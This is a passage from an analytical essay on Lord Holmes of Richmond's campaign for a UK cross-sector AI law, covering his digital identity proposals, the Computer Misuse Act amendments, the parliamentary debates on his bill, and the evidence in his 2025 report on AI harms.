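# Lord Holmes of Richmond on AI risk, regulation and innovation

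## Lord Holmes's background and work on inclusion and digital identity

Chris Holmes, Lord Holmes of Richmond, is a Conservative member of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament. Since November 2023 he has campaigned for a British law on artificial intelligence covering every sector of the economy. Governments of both main parties have preferred to leave AI to the existing regulators in each field. Holmes argues that "right-sized" regulation, meaning rules proportionate to the risk, protects people and gives firms the certainty to invest. He came to AI after working on disability rights and financial technology and taking part in a long debate about how people prove who they are online. That earlier work explains much of what he wants from an AI law.

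### Career and declared interests

Holmes lost his sight at 14. He later swam for Great Britain at four Paralympic Games, winning nine gold medals, five silver and one bronze, and then practised as a commercial lawyer. He entered the Lords in September 2013 and has sat as a Conservative except between July 2019 and October 2020, when he had no party affiliation. UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* lists his past committees, including Digital Skills (2014–15), Artificial Intelligence (2017–18), Democracy and Digital Technologies (from 2019) and Science and Technology (2021–24). He joined the Communications and Digital Committee in January 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Lord Holmes of Richmond*.

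Peers must declare relevant interests when they speak, and Holmes's have changed during the campaign. UK Parliament's *Interests declared by members of the Special Public Bill Committee* lists him on the advisory board of Circulor, a supply-chain tracing firm, while he was examining a bill on electronic trade documents in the winter of 2022–23. When he introduced his AI bill in November 2023, and again in the debates of March and May 2024, he declared that he advised Boston Limited, a supplier of computer servers. On 4 March 2025, the day he reintroduced the bill, he named the AI recruitment firm Socially Recruited, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025), part of the official record of debates. Westminster Brief's *Lord Holmes of Richmond* shows that by 21 July 2025 he was declaring seats on the global advisory board of Endava, a software services company,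 and on the science and technology advisory committee of the Crown Estate, which manages the Crown's land and seabed. He had added the law firm Simmons and Simmons by 17 November 2025, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Debate* (2025), and Submer, which makes cooling equipment for data centres, by 26 March 2026, according to Hansard (2026).

It is not obvious whether these interests would incline Holmes towards or against regulation. A recruitment firm that uses AI would take on new duties under his bill, while a law firm would gain work advising on them.

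### British AI policy since 2023, and the AI bill

In March 2023 the Conservative government published a white paper that set out principles for AI, such as transparency, fairness and accountability, and asked regulators to apply them without any new legal duty to do so. In May 2024 Lord Leong, speaking for Labour in the Lords, said that a Labour government would "urgently introduce binding regulation". Labour won the election that summer and used its first King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned legislation, to commit to rules for the developers of the most powerful models. In July 2025 ministers were preparing a consultation, and in November the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, would not give Holmes a date for a bill. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill, only a "regulating for growth" bill with powers to set up regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised,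 small-scale trials of new products with real customers. In July 2026 Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and broke up the science and technology department. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* reports that the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, moved to the prime minister's office and that Kanishka Narayan attends cabinet as AI minister.

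Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill is a private member's bill, so no minister is sponsoring it, and few such bills become law. He explained its nine clauses at the second reading on 22 March 2024, in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024). The bill would create an AI Authority to identify gaps between the existing regulators, and would put the white paper's principles into statute. Businesses would need an AI responsible officer, answerable for safe and fair use, though Holmes stressed that this is a role and that a start-up would not have to hire anyone to fill it. Suppliers would have to label goods and services that involve AI, and report to the Authority any third-party data or intellectual property they had used. Other clauses cover sandboxes, public engagement, definitions, offences and the bill's extent across the United Kingdom. Holmes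 called public engagement "probably the most important clause in the Bill", an unusual emphasis for a regulatory statute but one that fits his record on digital identity.

No peer tabled an amendment, so the bill skipped its committee stage and passed the Lords on 10 May 2024. The general election ended its progress before the Commons could debate it. Holmes reintroduced it on 4 March 2025 with the text unchanged, as Whittaker noted in *AI Regulations for the UK* for the law firm Burges Salmon. It never had a second debate, and Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists no activity after the day it was introduced. Private members' bills do not carry over between parliamentary sessions, so the 2025 version lapsed when the session closed in spring 2026. Holmes went back to asking questions, and on 4 June 2026 he opened a short debate on whether there was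 a case for a cross-sector AI bill. He told peers that his one-word answer was yes, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief.

### Technology and inclusion

Holmes traces his interest in technology to his blindness. In a 2021 Biometric Update interview, *Lord Holmes discusses state of digital identity in the UK*, he called the experience of technology as an enabler "absolutely foundational". He touch-types and uses screen-reading software. He describes technology and inclusion as the "golden threads" of his work. He also pays attention to technology that excludes people. During the pandemic, some online health services checked patients' identities through credit-reference companies, which relied on the electoral roll. People who had kept their names off the open register, often for their own safety, failed the check and could not use the service. Most patients passed, but those who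 failed were disproportionately vulnerable people.

In 2018 the government asked Lord Holmes to find out why so few disabled people sat on the boards of public bodies. In the *Lord Holmes Review*, he found that only 3% of more than 6,000 appointees had reported a disability, compared with 18.3% of people of working age. The true share may have been higher, because the government did not know whether another 35% of appointees were disabled. Among those who had answered the question, the share was 5%. Disabled applicants were also less likely to be appointed. In 2017/18, 6.8% of them were successful, compared with 8.1% of other applicants. Holmes blamed, among other things, selection criteria that rewarded seniority and time served in a sector, and a reliance on a single panel interview.

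His summary has sixteen recommendations. He wanted an interim target of 11.3% disabled appointees by 2022, a one-off exercise to fix the data followed by a yearly stocktake, and published figures for each department. Disabled applicants who met the minimum criteria should get an interview if they wanted one. Departments should try other ways of assessing people, train their panels and recruit more disabled panellists, and the government should set up a mentoring programme for disabled candidates. His example for data collection was Scotland, where applicants could not continue with the online form until they had ticked yes, no or "prefer not to say", so the authorities knew the disability status of 96% of appointees.

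In June 2019 the government accepted every recommendation of *The Lord Holmes Review* (2018) in principle, according to the review's official page. Eighteen months later, Holmes (2020) reported in *New report finds lack of progress on govt diversity commitments* that the government had still not implemented them. Ministers had agreed to principles but done very little, and Holmes now makes a similar complaint about AI. The review also deals with a hiring process that screens out a group of people without anyone having decided to exclude them, and when Holmes argues for an AI law, his first example is usually a job applicant rejected by an algorithm.

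His November 2017 report on distributed ledgers is more speculative. A distributed ledger is a database that every participant holds a copy of. In a blockchain, the best-known kind, software cryptographically seals each batch of records and links it to the previous batch, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. In *Tech*, the article that launched the report, Holmes suggested that a ledger at the passport office might bring a gain of £500 million by defeating forged documents, and that one in the health service might recover some of the estimated 25,000 days spent checking doctors' identities and employment histories. He claimed only that these uses deserved investigation, not that they were the best ones.

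The recommendations were modest. *Think tanks call for Whitehall investment in blockchain* (Trendall, 2017) lists joint projects between departments, pilots, efforts to make senior and middle managers aware of the technology, and a neutral body to give policy and technical advice. In *DLT Update 2020 RFIT* (2021), Holmes summarised them as ministerial leadership, research, standards and proof-of-concept trials. Some trials took place. The Scottish Government's *Distributed Ledger Technologies in Public Services* gives several examples, including a prototype the tax authority built to coordinate the 28 organisations that work at the border. By 2020 Holmes was complaining of "reverse crow barring", or forcing blockchain onto problems that did not need it. In *Hype or (game changing) Ledger?*, he still thought the technology worth exploring, but expected many of the ventures launched in the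 boom to run out of money without finding a use. The passports and the doctors' checks both involve proving who somebody is, and Holmes kept pressing that part of the report in Parliament.

### How a person could prove one fact

Trendall also describes 2017 work by the think tank Reform, which distinguished four types of identity system by who controls the data. In a centralised system, a single body holds all the data, while in a federated system linked organisations share that role. In a user-centric system, such as Estonia's, an individual or an administrator can control one identity across several authorities. With self-sovereign identity, people hold their own credentials and choose what to disclose. Holmes favours self-sovereign identity and likes to explain it through age. He asked Biometric Update whether a shop or website that requests a date of birth needs it, or only needs to know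 that the customer is over 18.

A customer buying wine can use a digital credential to prove she is over 18 without giving the shop her date of birth. The passport office, which already knows that date, has put it into a credential, signed it with a secret cryptographic key and sent it to a wallet app on her phone. At the till, the shop's device requests proof that she is over 18. If she approves, the wallet derives a proof from the credential and sends it to the device, which checks it against the passport office's public key, which anyone can look up. The shop then knows that the passport office vouches for her being over 18, but has no date of birth to store or lose. Nobody has to contact the passport office, so it doesn't learn where she buys her wine.

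A simple way to prove age is for the issuer to sign a separate statement, "over 18", which the wallet can show without revealing anything else. Holmes has in mind a more sophisticated method, a zero-knowledge proof. The wallet proves mathematically that it holds a date *d*, signed by the issuer, and that *d* is at least 18 years before today, without revealing *d*. The same credential can then be used for checks the issuer never anticipated, such as whether the holder is under 26.

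The phrase "no central record" needs qualifying, because the passport office still keeps its file. The design avoids a single database that every shop must query, along with the log of people's movements that those queries would create. The wallet must still check that the person with the phone is the person in the credential, usually by a PIN or a face scan, and issuers need a way to cancel credentials when a phone goes missing. None of this requires a blockchain, since issuers' keys and cancellations can be published either on a ledger or in an ordinary signed list. Lord Ashton of Hyde, answering for the government in Hansard's *Distributed Ledger Technologies* (2018), said that whether to create a single digital identity came first and that the choice of ledger technology was "a secondary question", which seems the right order.

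Holmes bases his rules for a digital identity system on twelve published principles of self-sovereign identity, which he sets out in full in *There's a real prize for the UK to lead*. The system must not depend on a central authority, people can take their data elsewhere, and each transaction discloses only the minimum data. The fifth principle makes participation voluntary. People may also appoint agents or guardians to act for them, which matters to anyone who cannot easily manage a phone.

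He has not always kept to this model. In a May 2021 post, Holmes (2021) recommended the twelve principles but also praised a "trusted and effective government-issued central digital ID", which could help the 17% of people who had no passport at the 2011 census. Speaking to Biometric Update, he commended an industry executive's proposal to reuse identities that banks have already verified, which would reach 97% of adults at once. This would be quick and practical, but it is a federated system that leaves the banks in charge. Holmes appears to care more about wide access, little disclosure and systems that work together than about any one architecture.

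### The amendments and the ministers' replies

In March 2021 Holmes proposed an amendment to the Financial Services Bill that would have required the Secretary of State to publish plans, within six months of the bill's passage, for a distributed digital identity for people and companies in the financial sector. The identity would have had to be inclusive, available nationwide and able to adapt to new technology such as quantum computing, and the government would have had to run a public engagement campaign alongside it. Baroness Neville-Rolfe, a fellow Conservative, thought six months was too long. Ministers did not support the amendment, but they accepted another of his amendments to the bill, which lets shops give cashback without a purchase.

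The proposal would have required ministers to produce a plan and discuss it with the public, but it would not have created an identity system. Holmes wanted public discussion because, as he argued in the article on the twelve principles, people have no reason to feel anything but suspicion towards a scheme they could not influence. His model was Baroness Warnock's committee on fertility treatment in the 1980s, which he believed had turned a frightened argument into a measured one. The engagement clause in the AI bill follows the same reasoning.

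On 20 May 2021 Holmes asked in an oral question what plans the government had for a distributed digital identity protocol. Baroness Barran referred him to a draft "trust framework", a set of rules for identity providers that the government had published that February. She said a new version would appear in the summer and a consultation on legislation within the year. When Holmes asked which sectors would see trials, she named healthcare, tourism, housing, conveyancing and insurance, all subject to the spending review. She committed the government to regulating a market of providers, but not to any specifically distributed approach.

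He returned to the subject during the Lords committee stage of the Crime and Policing Bill, when Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed an amendment on the theft of digital identities. English law mostly deals with identity theft by punishing what the thief does next, such as fraud. In *Amendment 359*, Holmes supported the proposal "to every last sentence" and told the minister that it would be indefensible to leave digital identity unprotected by the criminal law. He argued that if the state wants people to use a digital identity to reach its services, it has to protect that identity. He also said that "mandation", meaning compulsion, was "clearly problematic", and that the government ought to set out its reasons and the benefits.

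### Compulsion and the end of the national scheme

In September 2025 Keir Starmer's government announced a national digital ID, which it intended to make mandatory for right-to-work checks. Millions of people signed a petition against it, and ministers dropped the compulsory element in January 2026, according to Computer Weekly. The King's Speech in May included a voluntary version for anyone who wanted easier access to public services.

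That met Holmes's stated objection but did not satisfy other critics. Campaigners warned that voluntary systems can become unavoidable in practice, according to an article from Bangor University that month. The article also quoted Elizabeth Anderson of the Digital Poverty Alliance, a charity, who feared that offline alternatives would become "slow, complex, or difficult to access". More than 1.5 million people in Britain have no smartphone. The Liberal Democrat MP Lisa Smart called the budget "obscene" and objected to people having to hand over data to go about their lives, according to Biometric Update's *The UK national digital ID is dead*.

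Self-sovereign identity is a good answer to Smart's point about data, because a wallet that proves one fact shares very little data. It is a weaker answer to Anderson, because the right not to take part is of limited use to a person without a smartphone if the paper route has a three-week queue. A real choice would also need a guaranteed offline service. Holmes has said that a digital ID must include everyone "across the piece", but his 2021 proposals left open what a service would owe to someone who declined to use a digital ID.

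On 18 July 2026 a spokesperson for Burnham said he would scrap the digital ID scheme when he became prime minister two days later, as Reuters' *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme* (2026) reported. A cross-party committee of lawmakers had already called the scheme a "fiasco". In AFP's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026), the spokesperson said the time and money would go to needs such as the cost of living. Employers would still have to check every worker's right to work. Full Fact's *Is Labour on track to introduce mandatory digital IDs* (2026) recorded that Burnham confirmed the decision on 20 July. As a young MP, Burnham had worked on Tony Blair's failed identity card, and he had warned Starmer how much attention it consumed. The Institute for Government, a think tank, blamed a secretive and rushed process in which ministers added public consultation at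 the end, whereas Holmes had asked in 2021 for consultation to come first.

Digital identity has continued despite the cancellation. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, described a reasonably solid base of laws, standards and existing services in *Managing digital identity* (September 2026). It also found that in countries without a history of mandatory identity systems, success depends on people finding a digital identity useful and wanting to use it, which supports Holmes's view of compulsion.

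The auditors raised the difficulty of matching people to their records, which Holmes's favourite example leaves out. A customer can prove she is over 18 without saying who she is, but paying her a pension or finding her medical notes requires the right file. British public services identify people by different numbers, including National Insurance numbers, NHS numbers and taxpayer references, and a digital wallet does not link those records. Holmes has stressed the need for interoperability, but much of the obstacle lies in old departmental databases that no identity credential can repair. The government has yet to decide whether to build its own wallet or rely on private providers working under the trust framework to which Baroness Barran referred Holmes in 2021.

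## The case for "right-sized" regulation

Holmes rejects the idea that Parliament must choose between protecting people from AI and letting firms innovate. He told a Fortune conference in London that the choice was "complete nonsense", as Hogg reported in *‘Complete nonsense’ to choose between AI innovation and regulation* (2025). He had said much the same at the second reading of his bill in March 2024. He filled out the argument in a February 2026 briefing, *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation*, and again when he opened the short debate of 4 June 2026, which Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces. It runs like this:

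1. Regulation and innovation are compatible, provided the rules are proportionate to the risk.
2. Firms and citizens need "clarity, consistency and coherence", so that they know the rules and meet the same ones in every field.
3. Voluntary principles, which each regulator applies in its own field, cannot supply that.
4. Britain therefore needs a law that covers every sector and rests on principles instead of detailed rules.

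Hardly anyone in Parliament disputes that regulation and innovation can coexist. Holmes concedes that heavy-handed rules would stifle innovation, and Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government in June, agreed that regulation and growth are not a trade-off. The dispute is over how much consistency AI needs and whether existing regulators can provide it. Holmes's briefing argues that they can't, because many lack AI expertise, some fields have no competent regulator, firms may ignore voluntary principles, and people harmed by an automated decision often have no clear way to challenge it.

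### The precedents

In June Holmes pointed to the telecoms regulation "of some decades ago", which he called a key enabler of British business. He did not say which rules he meant, but he was probably referring to the regime that followed the Telecommunications Act 1984, when the government privatised British Telecom and set up a regulator, Oftel. Oftel made British Telecom connect its rivals' calls, and a new phone company could hardly have found customers otherwise. This is a good example of regulation creating a market, although Oftel was dealing with one dominant firm that owned the network, and AI has no exact equivalent.

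His other favourite is the regulatory sandbox that the Financial Conduct Authority opened for financial technology firms in 2016. At the second reading, according to Hansard, he measured its success by the "well over 50 jurisdictions" that had copied it. That is evidence that the idea is popular with regulators, but not that the firms or their customers did better.

Clause 3 of UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* copies the financial model almost unchanged. The sandboxes would be open to authorised firms, firms that need authorisation, and technology companies that work with firms doing regulated activities. This makes sense in finance, where a start-up needs permission to sell many products and a sandbox gives it quick, limited access to the market. But software that ranks job applicants needs no licence, so its maker would have little to gain from a sandbox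 and might not qualify to enter one.

Oftel and the Financial Conduct Authority each specialised in one industry, as medicines regulators do. In 2024 Viscount Chandos cited evidence from a representative of the drug company Merck that life sciences thrive in countries with strong regulation. All three cases support Holmes's claim that good rules can help business, but they are weak evidence for his conclusion, because ministers already favour specialist regulation. Data protection would be a better example for him, because it applies across the economy and has its own regulator, the Information Commissioner, who works alongside the specialists. Baroness Lloyd herself mentioned data protection in June as a law that already covers some uses of AI.

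Holmes also relies on the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case. He thinks it would let a short statute keep up with new technology, and contrasts this with the EU's AI Act "in all its 892 pages". Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice who supports cross-sector regulation, said of the common law in the June debate that "on its own it is not enough". Judges can only develop the law when somebody brings a case, and Holmes himself complains that people often don't know an algorithm has rejected them.

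Holmes does want a statute for the courts to interpret, so Thomas is not really contradicting him. But the bill would give judges little to interpret. Clause 2 obliges only the AI Authority to "have regard to" the principles, so an applicant could not use it to sue an employer. One of Holmes's examples also counts against the common law's adaptability. He praised the Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023 as proof that Parliament can legislate for new technology, but Parliament had to pass it because English law did not recognise possession of an electronic document.

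The economic case in the 2024 speech began with a PwC forecast that AI would raise global GDP by 14%, or $15.7 trillion, by 2030. The figure is in US dollars, though Labour's spokesperson later in the debate spoke of "up to £15 trillion". PwC published the estimate in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and did not measure the effect of regulation. The forecast is an upper estimate of how much larger the world economy could be in 2030 with AI than without it. PwC expected more than half of the gain to come from consumers buying more and better products.

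More recently, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) used OECD figures to estimate that AI could make Britain's economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That too is an estimate of the value of AI, not of an AI law. To argue that a law would add to growth, Holmes also needs to claim that people and firms will use AI more if they trust the rules around it. The committee also believes this, and it is plausible, but a global growth forecast is not evidence for it.

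### Loosening the Computer Misuse Act

Right-sized regulation can also mean less law. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, with no exception for researchers who look for security flaws to report them. Holmes argued in Computer Weekly that the Act inadvertently criminalises much of the research that protects Britain from cyberattacks.

His amendments to the UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* would have given the accused a defence if they proved either that their actions were necessary to detect or prevent crime, or that the public interest justified them. A companion amendment would have narrowed the definition of unauthorised access.

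Lord Vallance, the science minister, objected that the changes could create a loophole for cyber criminals, according to Computer Weekly's *Vallance rejects latest charge to reform UK hacking laws*. The CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign responds to withdrawal of amendment to update Computer Misuse Act* records that Holmes withdrew them at the minister's request on 28 January 2025. Vallance's objection seems fair for the public-interest defence, since almost any intruder could claim to have been exposing a weakness, and prosecutors would have to contest that claim each time. The objection is weaker against a defence based on preventing crime.

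Holmes later spoke for a similar defence during the Crime and Policing Bill, where peers again withdrew the amendments, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *CMA Amendments to Crime and Policing Bill withdrawn at Committee Stage*. By February 2026, his party's front bench in the Commons was making a milder request. Shadow minister Ben Spencer proposed requiring the government to review the need for a defence within a year, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026).

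### A five-person firm with a hiring tool

A design studio of five people that paid for an online tool to rank 200 job applications would need an AI officer, because clause 4 would require "any business which develops, deploys or uses AI" to designate one. The officer would have to ensure that the studio used the tool safely, ethically and without bias and, as far as reasonably practicable, that the data was unbiased. Clause 5 would require the studio to let auditors accredited by the AI Authority examine its processes and systems.

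There is no size threshold and no exemption for trivial uses, and Holmes told peers that he had deliberately defined AI broadly. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) gives email spam filters as an everyday use of AI. If spam filters count, the studio would probably need an officer even if it sorted the applications by hand.

Holmes is right that the studio would not have to hire anyone, but the role would still take up a larger share of a small firm's time than a large one's. If it takes one day a month, that is 12 of the roughly 1,100 days that five people work in a year, or about 1%. A company of 500 could spend ten times as long on the job and use only 0.1%.

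The officer also probably couldn't find out much. The studio can't see the data on which the supplier trained the tool, and its own records are too few to reveal much. If 20 of the 200 applicants are disabled and the tool shortlists 20 people, a fair tool would pick two disabled applicants on average. It would still pick none about 11% of the time by chance, so a shortlist without a disabled person would prove little. The supplier has results from thousands of employers and could spot a pattern that no single customer could, so auditing the supplier would be far more useful than auditing the studio.

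Under clause 2(1)(d) of the bill, any burden should be proportionate to its benefits, taking into account the risk, the cost and Britain's competitiveness. The AI Authority must have regard to that principle, but the Secretary of State must make the regulations on officers, after consulting the Authority. Those regulations must cover "any business". Ministers could later lighten the officer's duties, but clause 4 gives them no express power to excuse small firms. By contrast, regulations under clause 5 "may make different provision for different cases", which might allow a lighter audit for the studio.

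The bill's reporting requirements are narrower than Holmes suggested. He told peers that they would be "well understood by any business", but the section of the Companies Act that the bill would amend applies only to companies listed on a stock exchange, so the studio would have nothing to report.

Viscount Camrose, the Conservative minister who answered the 2024 debate, said it was too soon to require AI officers even for the most capable systems, and that the duty could become disproportionate "for most uses of AI". *will the ai officer see you now*, from the law firm Ropes & Gray, objected for a different reason. It argued that responsibility should not rest with one individual and that a firm's compliance, technology, product, personnel and legal teams all need a say. That advice is sensible for a bank, but a studio that has none of those teams can't use it.

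The bill as drafted is not right-sized for the studio. Holmes's principle would support changes such as an exemption for low-risk uses and an audit duty that falls mainly on suppliers. The bill skipped its committee stage, so peers never worked through these details.

### The June 2026 debate

Lord Harper and Lord Markham, both Conservatives, opposed a single AI regulator. Markham thought one body could not possibly act across business, health, education, defence and the media. He thought it "much more manageable" for every regulator to deal with AI in its own area. Holmes had answered this objection in 2024, when he said he was "most certainly not" proposing a "do-it-all, huge, cumbersome regulator". Under clause 1, the AI Authority would review the other regulators' work, align their approaches and look for gaps, without replacing them.

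Harper's position is closer to Holmes's than it sounds. He wants a short law requiring existing regulators to adopt a set of principles, balanced against their duties on growth. That would bind regulators more directly than the bill, which requires the Authority to "ensure alignment" but gives it no stated power to order regulators to act. Camrose had also expected to put a duty of this kind into law eventually. Lord Ranger raised a more awkward objection for Holmes in 2024. He pointed out that a body with so many functions, from monitoring risks across the economy to supporting innovators, would need "vast cross-cutting capability and resources", even if it never regulated any firms.

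Lord Young of Acton argued that red tape would favour established companies with compliance departments and penalise "scrappy upstarts". He would rather negotiate common rules with the United States and write them into trade agreements. Holmes replies that "right-touch" regulation is good for innovators and investors too. Lord Black of Brentwood offered some evidence for that. Google had not left the country after the competition regulator imposed binding requirements on its search business, and it had just announced that it would give publishers more control over their work. But those requirements were aimed at one very powerful company, while the duty to appoint an officer would apply to everyone, and Young's argument against that duty is stronger.

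Baroness Harding, another Conservative, wanted a commission modelled on the Warnock committee that Holmes admires, then a green paper and a white paper, before any law. Holmes wants to legislate first and have the AI Authority run the public engagement afterwards. "We know what to do," he told the debate. Harding's route would probably produce a law with firmer public support, but it would also be slow. The Warnock committee began work in 1982, and Parliament passed the resulting Act in 1990. Harper was already complaining that the Online Safety Act had taken seven years.

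Thomas gave the best argument for consistency. He listed the problems that AI raises in legal services, including confidentiality, bias, copyright and automated decisions, and said they were "exactly the same as exist elsewhere". He wanted one set of principles, adjusted for each sector where necessary. Baroness Antrobus, a Labour peer, thought that warfare at least needed its own approach, but the bill makes no exception for defence.

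Baroness Lloyd defended regulation at the point of use. She said that regulators know their markets, and that the government had written to 19 of them in January asking for plans to enable safe innovation with AI. She argued that a single AI regulator for legal services would risk duplicating the work of existing bodies. When Holmes asked how people could expect consistent treatment as they met AI in health, education, tax and benefits, she replied that consistency is not always the most important principle, since an energy regulator, for instance, has to think about decarbonisation. Her answer is reasonable, because regulators with different objectives will sometimes be right to treat the same technology differently.

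But Holmes had also asked what happens in a field with no competent regulator, and she did not answer before the sitting ended. In recruitment, his usual example, the Equality Act forbids discrimination and data protection law covers automated decisions, but no regulator is responsible for the field as a whole. In education, by contrast, Lord Young of Cookham observed in 2024 that one department and three other bodies share responsibility, and he asked which of them was looking at AI that marks homework. He had searched the government's papers for a list of all the regulators and what they regulate, but never found one. He said the clause requiring a gap analysis should survive even if the rest of the bill failed.

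That clause is the hardest part of the bill to argue against. It would cost little, place no burden on firms and show whether the domain-specific approach leaves gaps. It would not fill those gaps, though. When the regulators gave evidence to MPs and peers in February 2026, they asked for more money as well as coordination, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026).

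### The Joint Committee's stronger regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, heard that evidence. After ten sessions, it concluded in September 2026 that the law on AI was "patchy and confused", that no single body coordinated its regulation, and that people could be harmed and have no means of redress. It called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Holmes describes similar problems, but the committee's proposals go much further than his.

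The AI Authority in Holmes's bill would mostly coordinate other regulators. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants an independent body that takes up people's concerns about AI, sets codes of practice and punishes wrongdoing (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). That body could also pull systems off the market, as Rijo reported in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them, and the law would ban some uses, such as software that infers people's emotions. Holmes's bill has no approval stage and no list of bans, although ministers could create offences and fines under clause 8. The objections that Harper and Markham raised in June apply much better to the committee's regulator than to Holmes's.

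Yet the committee took more care than Holmes over the size of the regulatory burden. The duties it proposed would vary with risk, with lighter ones for planning social events, shopping and simple administrative tasks. They would also vary with a firm's place in the supply chain. The committee found that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the businesses that use their products, and that those businesses are often less able to spot a problem.

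The design studio's duties would not necessarily be light, because the committee suggested the EU's AI Act as a starting point for defining them, and that Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use. But the company that built the hiring tool would have to do most of the work, and a studio that used AI only to filter its email would have very little to do. This approach is closer to what Holmes means by "right-sized" than clause 4 of his own bill is.

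The government had two months, until 14 November, to respond to the Joint Committee. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, revealed little in a letter to the Commons business committee on 23 September, writing that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). Four days after the deadline, the business committee published a report calling for targeted legislation and a strategy to explain how existing and new laws would fit together. The Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which a group of campaigners and academics sent to Andy Burnham on 1 December, complained that the Joint Committee had still received no reply.

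## Bias, transparency and public trust in the 2025 report

A week before he reintroduced the AI bill, Holmes tried to show whom it was for in *8 Realities, 8 Billion Reasons to Regulate* (Holmes, 2025). The report describes eight people at "the sharp end" of AI: the benefit claimant, the job seeker, the transplant patient, the creative, the voter, the scam victim, the teenager and the teacher. Holmes calls them archetypes drawn from real situations, and gives each a page of research and news reports, followed by the clauses of the bill that could help. He launched the report on 26 February 2025 at a roundtable of campaigners, unions, researchers and peers, according to Computer Weekly's *Lord Holmes warns of increasingly ‘urgent’ need to regulate AI*.

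Nobody can check what happened to an archetype, so the argument depends on the evidence behind it, which is uneven. For the voter, Holmes cites research that found 16 viral cases of AI-enabled misinformation in Britain and concluded that AI had not meaningfully affected election results. He then turns to the damage to trust, citing a survey in which three-quarters of the public expected misinformation to affect the result at least somewhat. The survey measured what people feared, and warnings about deepfakes could have raised the figure as much as the deepfakes did.

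The scam victim has a real precedent from 2019, when a fraudster used a cloned voice to trick the head of a British energy firm. But Holmes's figure of £459.7 million for payments that victims were tricked into making includes scams that did not use AI. The teenager, who confides only in a chatbot, resembles a 14-year-old in an American lawsuit against the company behind Character.ai, so the evidence is an allegation. The teacher has suffered no harm and wants to know which AI tools work.

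### The 200,000 housing benefit claimants

The report describes a benefit claimant who has lost universal credit, possibly because of an algorithm, and cannot find out why or where to appeal. Holmes also writes that an algorithm wrongly flagged 200,000 people on a different benefit, housing benefit, as possible cases of fraud or error. That figure comes from a 2024 investigation by the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

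The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores every housing benefit claim each month and marks the 400,000 with the highest scores. Councils review some of these, usually by asking for documents. The score predicts whether a claimant's circumstances have changed, according to DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative re-launch* (2020). It doesn't predict fraud, and a review can raise a payment as well as lower it. In a 2019 pilot with 16 councils, 64% of high-risk reviews changed the payment, compared with 22% of medium-risk ones.

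Once the scheme was running nationally, the success rate for high-risk claims was only 34%. Big Brother Watch's *Inside the UK's Poverty Panopticon* explains where Holmes's figure of 200,000 comes from. Over three years, the algorithm flagged almost 380,000 people whose payments were correct, which implies about 575,000 reviews in all. At the pilot's success rate, which Big Brother Watch puts at 68%, about 184,000 reviews would have been needless. The difference is roughly 200,000, so Holmes's figure covers only the needless reviews beyond the number expected from the pilot, and the total was nearly twice as high. With the DWP's own pilot rate of 64%, the excess would be about 173,000.

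Even the 34% figure may overstate how well the algorithm performs. DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative* (2021) lets councils count a review as successful if the claimant never replies and loses the benefit, and some of those people may have been entitled to it. Still, about one review in three led to a change, a higher rate than the pilot's for medium-risk claims, so the score probably does help identify claims worth checking.

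A review can harm claimants whose payments are correct. Test Valley Borough Council's *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy* tells claimants that being selected does not mean they are under suspicion, but it also warns that the council will suspend the claim of anyone who fails to complete the review within a month. Someone who is ill or misses the letter could therefore lose rent money they were entitled to.

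It is less clear that this example involves AI. The DWP says a related model, which measures how well councils manage their claims, uses ordinary regression equations with inputs such as age, gender and savings. Universal credit would have been a better example, because the DWP uses machine learning there. In July 2025, a few months after Holmes's report, Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* described internal documents on the model that screens almost a million advance payment requests a year. The documents showed statistically significant disparities by characteristics such as age and nationality.

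Disparities can arise without unfair treatment if mistakes are more common in one group than another. Outsiders have struggled to judge whether the disparities are unfair because the DWP refused to publish its 2024 fairness analysis, saying that disclosure would undermine the model. Holmes's complaint about secrecy is therefore better supported than his statistic.

His bill would do little about it, though, because the duties to appoint an AI officer and accept audits fall on "any business", which would not normally include a government department. Yet Roger Taylor, the first chair of the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, told the launch roundtable that government was probably the most significant area where AI was unregulated. Holmes seems to have noticed the problem, because on this page he also recommends a bill by Lord Clement-Jones that would set mandatory rules for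 automated decisions in the public sector.

### A rejected job applicant

The job seeker is a recent graduate who keeps applying for suitable jobs, never gets an interview and suspects the software is to blame. Holmes's main evidence is an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO examined developers and suppliers of AI recruitment tools, all of which had agreed to take part.

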